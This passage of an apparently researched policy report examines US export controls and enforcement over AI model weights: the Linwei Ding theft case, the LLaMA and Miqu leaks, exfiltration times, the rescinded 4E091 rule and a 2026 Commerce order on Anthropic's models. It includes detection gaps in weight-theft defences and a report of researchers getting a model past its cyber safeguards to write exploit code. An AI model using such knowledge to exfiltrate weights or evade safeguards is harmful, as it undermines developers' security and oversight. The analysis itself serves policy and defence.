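Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. But he thought the dates were a problem for the espionage counts. Ding had copied the files by spring 2023, while most of the evidence about the Chinese state, such as his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, came from that autumn and winter. Prosecutors cited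 a December 2023 download as a later act of theft. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, Chhabria replied that they had never linked the theft to Ding's intention to work with state bodies.

On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). This was despite his earlier ruling, reported by Courthouse News, that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal.

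Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison for Ding, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. The defence wanted three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria as calling Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also repay Google about $189,000. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports $25,000.

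The sentence was short, but it exceeded the standard range, which NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives as zero to six months. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, and a range that low implies that the court counted little or no loss, since Google still had its documents. A developer whose weights were stolen might be able to prove a larger loss. The guidelines let a judge estimate loss from the cost of developing the stolen information, and a company can calculate the cost of a training run more easily than that of a set of design documents.

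### Why prosecutors did not use export law

The joint Justice and Commerce strike force coordinated the 2025 indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Lawyers from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section helped prosecute the case, but none of the fourteen charges was an export offence. Prosecutors rarely explain why they leave out a charge, though the facts suggest some reasons.

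To bring an export charge, prosecutors would have had to show that Ding had exported the files. Their case rested on copies he made for himself, and his lawyer denied that he had given them to anyone. Prosecutors also could not easily have treated his access to the files in California as a deemed export, because he had been a US permanent resident since 2021 and so was exempt from that rule. Under trade-secret law, it was enough that he had copied the files without permission, wherever the account's servers were.

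The upload of 2 December 2023 comes closer to an export, because Ding made it from China. If the files passed through a device there, they had left the United States, even if nobody else saw them. Prosecutors would then have had to show that each file needed a licence, and a BIS engineer would have had to classify the documents one by one. The control list covers technology for developing or producing certain advanced chips, which may include some of the TPU specifications but perhaps not a description of scheduling software. Prosecutors would also have had to convince the jury that Ding knew he was breaking the law by taking the files abroad. It was much easier to prove that he knew the files were secret, because he had signed an employment agreement and Google's code of conduct.

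The maximum sentence can't have been the reason, since an export crime carries up to 20 years. Export charges would also have avoided the problem that defeated the espionage counts. If an engineer copies a model's weights in spring and finds a buyer linked to the Chinese state in autumn, the copying is theft but not espionage on Chhabria's reasoning. But sending the file in autumn is a separate act, and it is an export violation if the buyer is on the Entity List, whatever the engineer intended in spring. If BIS has not listed the buyer, which might be a start-up founded a few months earlier, prosecutors would need to prove a forbidden end use.

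On 19 October 2026, the State Department used a different power and sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreign companies that knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The State Department did not need to show that any file had crossed a border. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and complains that it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, although prosecutors allege that a MiraclePlus affiliate received a 7 per cent stake.

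The sanctions may freeze the companies' American assets and restrict their banking, which could hurt an incubator that deals with foreign investors. But the sanctions came almost three years after Google found the uploads, so if Zhisuan received any of the documents, it has had plenty of time to use them.

### LLaMA and Miqu

A competitor would have to study the documents in Ding's files and turn them into a working system, whereas model weights are usable at once. On two well-known occasions, weights have spread across the internet within days.

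Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (weights), on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the anonymous forum 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

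Forum users and journalists therefore knew about the leak almost as soon as Meta did. The leaker had probably received the files through Meta's application process or from someone who had applied successfully. Meta defended its approach to releasing models and sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but it could not retrieve the files. By mid-March, volunteers had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of the release. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for most commercial purposes.

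BIS could have done very little about LLaMA. The control list had no entry for weights in 2023, so Meta could send them to approved researchers in most countries without a licence. Once the files were on a public site, they arguably counted as published and fell outside the EAR. Anyone who joined the torrent could see other participants' network addresses, so a BIS analyst could have watched copies arrive in China in real time but would have had no obvious violation to charge.

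The second leak became public in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a model with 70 billion parameters, to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Users who ran it noticed that it performed unusually well and responded much like the models of the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on social media that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model.

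A model watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise its model later. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the owner can also tell whose copy leaked. This evidence is useful to an investigator only after a copy has turned up. Mensch didn't announce legal action, and suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

Miqu is a poor test of American enforcement because Mistral, which built it, is French. Mistral made the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published, so BIS would have struggled to find any controlled American content in it.

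In both cases the developer had chosen to share the files, so the original download did not look suspicious. The leaks became known only because someone posted the files publicly. If a customer's employee had instead sent the same file to one company in Shenzhen, the developer would have seen no sign of it.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of a weights file gives the developer some protection that Google did not have for its documents. At one byte per parameter, a file has as many bytes as the model has parameters. A connection of one gigabit per second moves 125 million bytes a second, so the times are:

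| Parameters | File size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 7 gigabytes | about 1 minute |
| 70 billion | 70 gigabytes | about 9 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes |

Real transfers are usually somewhat slower, and weights stored at two bytes per parameter take twice as long. Even so, a thief with an ordinary office connection could copy a very large model in an afternoon, so an investigator who starts the next morning can only find out what happened.

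But a terabyte is a lot of data to move out of one place. If each of Ding's 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, they came to 1.4 gigabytes, about one seven-hundredth of the trillion-parameter file, and he uploaded them over almost a year. On most corporate networks, uploads that small would be hard to notice among the video calls.

The servers that run a chatbot need to send little data because their answers are text. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second (tokens are word fragments of about four characters) sends about 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take 290 days. Even if the developer capped the server's traffic at ten times what it needs, copying the model would take about a month, which would give the security team time to notice.

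This works less well where people do research on the models and send complete copies between data centres. The developer can keep those transfers inside its own network and restrict what crosses the boundary, but it then has to know where every copy is stored.

### What the developer and its cloud provider can see

Only the developer knows which files are weights, who may open them and where they normally go, so it has the first chance to notice a theft, and often the only chance before the copy is complete.

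*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, examines how developers could use that position. It identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and defines five levels of security by the attacker each should be able to stop, from amateurs at the first level to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. Protection against insiders starts at the third. Among other measures, the report recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and set up a programme to detect insider threats.

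These measures also produce better evidence. If only ten people can read the weights file, and each must give a reason, an unexplained access is suspicious enough to justify a phone call that day. But the restrictions slow research, so the developer has a commercial reason to let more people in than a security adviser would like.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access to weights and limits on data leaving the systems that hold them. The controls were designed to stop sophisticated attackers outside government, but not the most capable insiders or states. In *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI proposed that weights stay encrypted until they reach chips whose identity has been verified, though this was a proposal for the industry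 and not a description of its own systems. Google DeepMind has linked the security it recommends for its models to RAND's security levels.

Outsiders have to trust most of what companies say about their defences. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details, but even a full list of controls wouldn't show how quickly anyone reads the alerts. Google could have published a long list in 2022, the year one of its engineers began copying confidential AI files.

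If a developer rents its servers, the cloud provider may also have evidence of a theft, because it can see how much data leaves an account and the address that receives it. A terabyte sent to an unfamiliar address might trigger a warning if the customer has asked for one. The provider can't easily tell whether the data are weights or a routine backup, particularly if they are encrypted, and it doesn't know which of the customer's employees have permission to copy them. It may still have a useful record after the developer's own logs are gone, for example if the thief was an administrator who deleted them.

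### Who hears about a theft

Google reported Ding and its employees testified, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The FBI searched his home eight days after Google found the early uploads. Much of the government's success on the theft counts depended on this cooperation, which a company can choose not to give.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its employees but not the FBI or the public, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. That may have been correct, but OpenAI made the judgement alone, and an intelligence agency might have known something it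 did not.

The number of thefts that companies have confirmed is a poor guide to the number that have happened. To confirm a theft of weights, a company has to admit to customers and investors that someone else has its most valuable asset, and companies can't confirm thefts they haven't discovered.

The law does little to change this. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose cyber incidents that are material to investors, but they initially decide for themselves what is material. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so it would not count if a foreign laboratory secretly copied the weights and used them only to improve its own products.

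BIS's voluntary self-disclosure system does not fit these cases either, because a developer has not exported anything when an employee or intruder steals its weights. The developer may call the FBI, as Google did, and BIS might then join the case through the strike force.

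## The 2025 rule on model weights that was never enforced

BIS has written only one rule specifically for model weights, the January 2025 framework usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited exports of advanced chips to most countries and added entry 4E091 to the control list. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May Commerce announced that BIS would not enforce the rule. Its individual duties still show how much BIS could have learned about a breach if it had tried.

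### Which models the entry covered

4E091 covered the "parameters" of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The count included later training to adapt the model to a task, but not collecting and preparing the data. If an H200 chip ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed and rented for $2 an hour, a training run at the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million.

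BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability because the two tend to rise together and because developers decide how much compute to use before training starts. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies around the world already stored models trained with less, and foreign developers already offered them, so controlling those models would have achieved little.

Two notes narrowed the entry. The first excluded published weights, along with closed models made by giving published weights limited extra training. The second excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model if a better one was free to download. The limit on extra training in the first note was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the second note's threshold, whichever was higher.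 If matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, closed models would have come under control only from that figure upwards, and a company could have added 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model and kept the result outside the entry. Each better open model would have raised both figures.

This kept the control on the models that BIS cared about but made violations harder to prove. Developers could classify their own models, using guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS for a ruling. A weights file does not normally show how many operations were used to train the model, so BIS would have needed the developer's training logs or a cloud provider's bills. In a dispute, BIS might also have had to show how many operations it took to match the best open model on the day of the transfer, which depends on training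 methods that leading developers keep secret.

### Who needed a licence

The rule required a licence to send these weights to any country, including Canada. A licence exception lifted the requirement for companies headquartered and located in 18 partner countries and territories, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 could also keep weights in most other countries, but not in China or any other country in group D:5, if the facility met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse applications for recipients headquartered anywhere else, including Poland, India and Singapore.

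BIS asked for much less information about weights than about chips under the same exception. A chip exporter had to get a certificate in which the buyer promised not to pass the chips on, and had to send it to BIS if the buyer's total reached 253 million units of processing performance, or about 16,000 H200s. An exporter of weights needed no certificate and sent BIS nothing, but had to keep its own records.

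By listing weights as technology, BIS also brought them under the deemed export rule, but it exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partners. A Chinese engineer employed this way on a work visa could therefore open the weights in California without a licence.

BIS claimed jurisdiction over many weights that had never been in the United States. The 2025 rule listed the weights and treated advanced chips and servers as major components of a plant, which removed both obstacles BIS would otherwise face in applying the rule from the Bosch case to a foreign-trained model. A model trained in France on Nvidia chips therefore came under the EAR if it passed the threshold, and it remained under the EAR even after further training elsewhere.

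Taken literally, the rule required a Chinese company that trained a large closed model on controlled chips in Malaysia to get an American licence before taking the weights home. If the company trained the model on such chips in China, it needed a licence to give the weights to another Chinese company. BIS would have had no practical way to enforce the second requirement, and could have enforced the first only with help from the data centre in Malaysia.

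### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

For weights kept outside the partner countries, the security conditions were the most detailed part of the control. The main ones were that the operator had to:

- store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used;
- have an accredited outside assessor certify each year that the site met FedRAMP High, the standard US agencies use for cloud services that hold their most sensitive unclassified data;
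- have guards on patrol at all hours, or an alarm system with a 15-minute response;
- vet staff, keep out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country, and run a programme to detect insider threats;
- cap the speed at which each connection to the weights could send data out.

The last condition relies on the size of the file to make the weights slow to steal. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one that answers prompts. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 64 kilobytes a second. The chatbot server described earlier sends about 40 kilobytes a second, so it would have been below that rate.

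A data centre that met all these conditions would have been hard to steal from without leaving a trace. But BIS delayed them until 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule, and they applied to storage abroad. The rule did not generally require developers to protect weights stored in the United States in the same way, although an employee or intruder could copy them there too.

### The warning to cloud providers

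BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that should make an exporter ask more questions. BIS may treat a company that ignores one as if it had known of the violation. The 2025 rule added red flag 28, which applied when a company that rents out computing power helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer based outside the United States and the 18 partners.

BIS warned that the customer might then export the weights without a licence and that the provider might have "aided and abetted" the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

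This was aimed at the gap that BIS's 2009 opinion had left for foreign companies that train models on rented American chips. BIS still did not say who the exporter was, but it gave the provider a reason to care. The warning was also practical, because no provider could overlook a customer using 70 million chip-hours. Its weakness was that the provider could satisfy BIS by telling the customer about the licence requirement and had no duty to tell BIS about the customer.

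### Who would have noticed a breach

BIS also planned to approve data-centre operators in advance to receive large numbers of chips. Approved operators would have accepted extra duties, including on-site reviews of their records. The table lists each duty that concerned weights, who was best placed to notice a breach, and what BIS would have received.

| Duty | Who could notice first | What BIS would have received |
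|---|---|---|
| Classify the model correctly | The developer's engineers, who know the size of the training run | A request for a ruling, if the developer made one |
| Get a licence before sending weights abroad | The developer's staff | Nothing, because a breach means that nobody applied |
| Use the exception only for eligible recipients | The developer's lawyers | Nothing |
| Meet the security conditions abroad | The outside assessor, once a year | The assessor's certificate, if BIS asked for it |
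| Get a licence for foreign-made weights | The foreign developer or its data centre | Nothing |
| Ask foreign cloud customers about exports | The cloud provider's compliance staff | Nothing, unless the provider applied for a licence |
| Approved operators: report any failure to meet the conditions | The operator | The operator's own notice |

The assessors' certificates were the most promising of these records, because outsiders wrote them. To use them well, BIS would have needed a list of the foreign sites that held controlled weights, so that it could ask why a site had no certificate. The rule did not create such a list. Approved operators had to report their chips twice a year, but not the models they stored.

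### An unlicensed copy in Malaysia

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and in spring 2026 a Californian developer wanted faster service for its customers in Asia. Its closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, more than it would have taken to match the best open model. Without asking the legal department, its engineers copy the one-terabyte file of weights to rented servers in Malaysia. Other companies use the same storage, and no assessor has ever visited the building.

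The copy takes a little over two hours and generates no export filing. If the weights are end-to-end encrypted in transit in a way that meets BIS's conditions, the transfer is not yet an export. The breach happens when the Malaysian servers decrypt the weights to run the model, because the site fails the security conditions and the developer has no licence.

The data-centre operator sees a customer with busy servers, which is what it wants. A BIS officer checking the chips would find all of them in their racks. The officer could ask which models they were running, but would need to know that the answer mattered and who was renting the rack. The first person to notice is probably a lawyer at the developer who is listing the company's foreign sites for some other purpose, perhaps months later.

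The company then has to decide whether to report itself. If it does, BIS has an easy case, because the developer's records show how the model was trained, when the copy arrived and what kind of site it went to, and BIS does not have to prove that anyone knew about the rule. If the company deletes the copy and says nothing, BIS will learn of it only from an informant. Going by the SAP and Bosch cases, a company that reported itself in late 2026 might settle in 2028 or 2029.

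The penalty is hard to predict. Because there is no sale to value, BIS would probably have to use the fixed maximum of $374,474, less a discount for self-disclosure. If BIS persuaded a court to value the weights at their training cost, about $420 million on the assumptions above, the maximum would be about $840 million. A developer would worry more about BIS refusing its next licence for chips abroad than about the fine.

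If an administrator in Malaysia had also sent a copy to a laboratory in China, he would have committed a separate violation, and BIS would have had little chance of reaching him. The developer's violation, and so the fixed maximum penalty for it, would have been the same.

### Whether the control could have worked

The best argument that the control could have worked comes from BIS's own reasoning. BIS judged that developers closely guard their most advanced closed models, so the control did not depend on watching thousands of exporters. Because a training run would have cost $140 million or more, the rule would have covered only a few large companies. These companies need BIS's goodwill for chip exports, and they employ lawyers who would have read the rule. Even if BIS never opened a case, a listed control could have kept weights out of badly protected data centres by giving those lawyers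 a reason to check, as the tightened military-user rule did at Cadence.

BIS also expected little paperwork. It estimated that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add 800 submissions, and that each licence application would take about half an hour, or some 400 hours in total if all 800 were applications. BIS gave no separate figure for weights and did not estimate the cost of the security conditions, which would surely have been far higher than that of the forms. It did not analyse the effect on small businesses, and did not have to, because the 2018 Act let it issue the rule without first asking for public comment.

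BIS's text also supports the argument that nobody could have checked compliance from outside. BIS justified its presumption of denial by noting that anyone can copy and send weights with basic tools, and that after one diversion it would be difficult to stop them spreading. On that view, a penalty three years later would achieve little, so the control has to prevent the first diversion. Yet BIS would have depended on the companies to tell it how large a model was, where the copies were and whether anyone had taken one. An approved operator had 30 days to report chips stolen in transit. Nobody had a specific duty to report stolen weights, though an approved operator might have had to admit that its security had failed.

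The first argument is convincing for a developer's own decisions about where to store a model, which are most of what 4E091 regulated. It is much weaker for thefts and for foreign developers. BIS presented the control mainly as a way to keep weights from terrorists and hostile states, which would be more likely to steal weights than to receive them from a careless American company. The security conditions would have helped against theft, but only at the foreign sites.

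BIS could have improved the control with little effort by asking exporters to report each foreign site that held controlled weights, much as it asked chip exporters for certificates. There were so few developers that one analyst could have read every report. The reports would not have revealed secret copies, but honest developers would have filed them, and if BIS learned of an unreported site, it could easily have proved that the report was missing.

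### From non-enforcement to removal

In its 13 May 2025 announcement, Commerce argued that the AI Diffusion Rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Morrison Foerster adds that industry and allied governments had protested. These objections were mainly about the limits on chips. None of Commerce's reasons concerned weights in particular or BIS's ability to enforce a control on them.

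The announcement did not change the regulations. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Despite that title, 4E091 stayed on the control list for another 18 months. Companies had to judge the risk themselves, according to the law firm Pillsbury, because an agency that has chosen not to enforce a rule can later decide to enforce it.

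In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule, so 4E091 would have remained unenforced whatever it decided.

Chip exporters were also unsure what BIS had stopped enforcing. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and the 2025 rule had moved that requirement into a new section. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Model weights had no licence requirement of their own before BIS created 4E091 in January 2025, so non-enforcement left only the general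 rules on listed buyers, embargoed countries and forbidden uses.

BIS took a long time to replace the rule. It had told the public that it meant to rescind "portions" of it and issue a more streamlined framework. In February 2026 it sent a draft to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The rule that removed 4E091 took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two hardware provisions of the 2025 framework, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

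A company that moved covered weights without authorisation between May 2025 and November 2026 is probably safe from penalties. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hark* (1944) that revoking a regulation does not cancel liability for earlier violations, and the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. But the company could cite Commerce's announcement to argue that it had no fair warning, and a judge would probably sympathise.

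Now that 4E091 is gone, BIS restricts Chinese companies that train large models abroad mainly through its controls on chips. The new limit on computing for such companies equals about 760 H200s, which would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. In practice, training a model of the size that 4E091 covered would therefore require a data centre with a licence. BIS could write conditions about the finished weights into that licence, but it no longer has a general rule that stops the customer from taking them to China.

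When Commerce decided in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models, it wrote to the company instead of using 4E091, which was still on the control list. 4E091 would have been of little use because it covered copies of the weights, and the rule did not restrict access through an API.

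## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreigner. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

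### Three letters in eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an is-informed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to obtain an individually validated licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. BIS grants such a licence for a particular export after an application. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

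The order also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic's own foreign engineers in the United States lost access. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and because civil liability is strict, each foreigner it let in by mistake might have counted as a violation. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening. The British government's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

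Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps:

| Letter | Licence requirement | Access in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Both models, for every destination and every foreign person | Neither model, for anybody |
| 26 June | Lifted for Mythos 5 at listed organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees | Mythos 5 at a set of American organisations |
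| 30 June | Lifted for both models | Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July; Mythos 5 for approved partners |

The last letter had conditions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed to "detect and address" risks, which is a weaker duty than reporting them. But The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also lists a promise to report malicious activity to the government.

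Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller list of commitments. The company commits to giving officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, telling them about significant misuse and ways around its safeguards, and sending them its reports on attackers before publication. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the negotiations were work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

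### What is known about the motive

Lutnick cited laws on technology that foreign military intelligence services could use, but he did not explain in the first letter why these two models needed a licence. Commerce declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Most of the public explanation comes from Anthropic, which traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

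If those tests are sound, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and they cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. The same technique might have worked on harder tasks, and Commerce has published no assessment of whether it would. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

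*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this at his budget hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate Commerce office that tests advanced models.

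The evidence for a more serious motive is weaker. Hoefer mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group already had access to Mythos and might reverse-engineer it or use its answers to train a rival. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. The Next Web says only that officials feared such a group might gain access, and notes that the sourcing is anonymous. The published passages of the three letters do not mention China-linked access. The settlement also fits the Amazon report better, since a classifier that blocks one prompting technique would do little about a group that already had Mythos.

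Hoefer distinguishes two tests that officials might apply to a model. The first is whether the model gives an adversary something that other models do not, and Anthropic's defence depends on this test. The second is whether the model has a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is available. The second test is easier for an agency to apply because it does not require tracking every rival model, and it lets the agency act before a dangerous ability has spread. Commerce has not said which test it used, so other developers cannot tell from this case whether their next models are at risk.

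### An order that needed no detection

In the earlier cases, someone had to discover an export before BIS could act. In this case, no one has shown that any weights moved. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers noticed the problem first, and their report was the main evidence. Commerce acted within three days of the release and imposed no fine, but the eighteen-day loss of a product used by hundreds of millions of people may well have cost Anthropic more than most BIS penalties.

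BIS did not need agents to enforce the order. It knew which company had the models and where its executives were. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, so it had much to lose from defying the government. Anthropic could also shut off all outside use from its own servers, and anyone with an account could see that the models no longer worked.

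That last advantage applied only to the total shutdown. If Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans, BIS could not have checked from outside whether each user was American. Without asking Anthropic, it also had no way of knowing whether foreign engineers were still using the models inside the company or whether anyone had copied the weights.

A thief who had copied the Mythos weights before 12 June could have kept running the model throughout the shutdown, and without the classifiers, which are separate systems that Anthropic runs alongside it. The letter bound only Anthropic, and a more general rule would have affected the thief only if BIS knew who he was.

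A hidden buyer is a closer comparison because it uses the developer's official service. Suppose a Chinese military laboratory opens an account through a front company, as Iranian businesses did with SAP, and the front company is in Singapore. The developer has a name, a payment and a network address, which can all look normal. A rule about foreigners does not help it distinguish the front company from its other customers in Singapore. BIS could put the front company on the Entity List if it found out who was behind it. But according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global, by July 2026 BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

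The order influenced companies that never received it. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer, which the firm does not name, said it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat is credible because BIS can write to any American developer in a day.

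Anthropic's promise to disclose "malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos" may outlast the order. The 2025 rule on weights did not specifically require anyone to report their theft. The promise could be read to cover theft, although Anthropic's published list includes only misuse and ways around safeguards. The reports may go to CAISI or an intelligence agency, and BIS would then have to rely on the recipient to pass on anything that looked like an illegal export.

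Anthropic also keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. This gives investigators a record of what a user asked for, which the developer would not have if someone ran stolen weights elsewhere. But the BIS cases against SAP and Cadence took years, so investigators would have to ask Anthropic to preserve the data almost immediately.

### The two legal grounds

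Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they call it unprecedented to use this rule to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person.

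Commerce could answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, so it might want to control accounts in Toronto if it thought Chinese intelligence could get access to them. That argument is reasonable for a weights file, which cannot be recalled once a recipient passes it on, but weaker for an account, which Anthropic can close. It also does not explain why a Canadian engineer was riskier than an American one, who could share a password just as easily.

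The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Congress intended such controls to follow a process in which several departments identify the technology, consider whether foreigners are developing it too, and hear from the public. Kessler told the House committee that the order had no interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from licence applications. This is a good answer for section 744.22, but not for section 4817. Commerce's 2018 notice named AI as a possible subject for these controls, but it only asked for comments on a very broad category, so it would be weak support for an argument that Commerce had already identified the technology in these two models.

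Both grounds also assume that the EAR cover AI models. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before the word was used for chatbots. The definition also requires that the technology be needed for another item, and Lutnick did not name one.

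### Whether use through an API is an export

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce treated foreign customers' API access to the models as a release of the models to them. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's three advisory opinions, under which a customer who uses software on an American server has not received an export of it. The opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of June.

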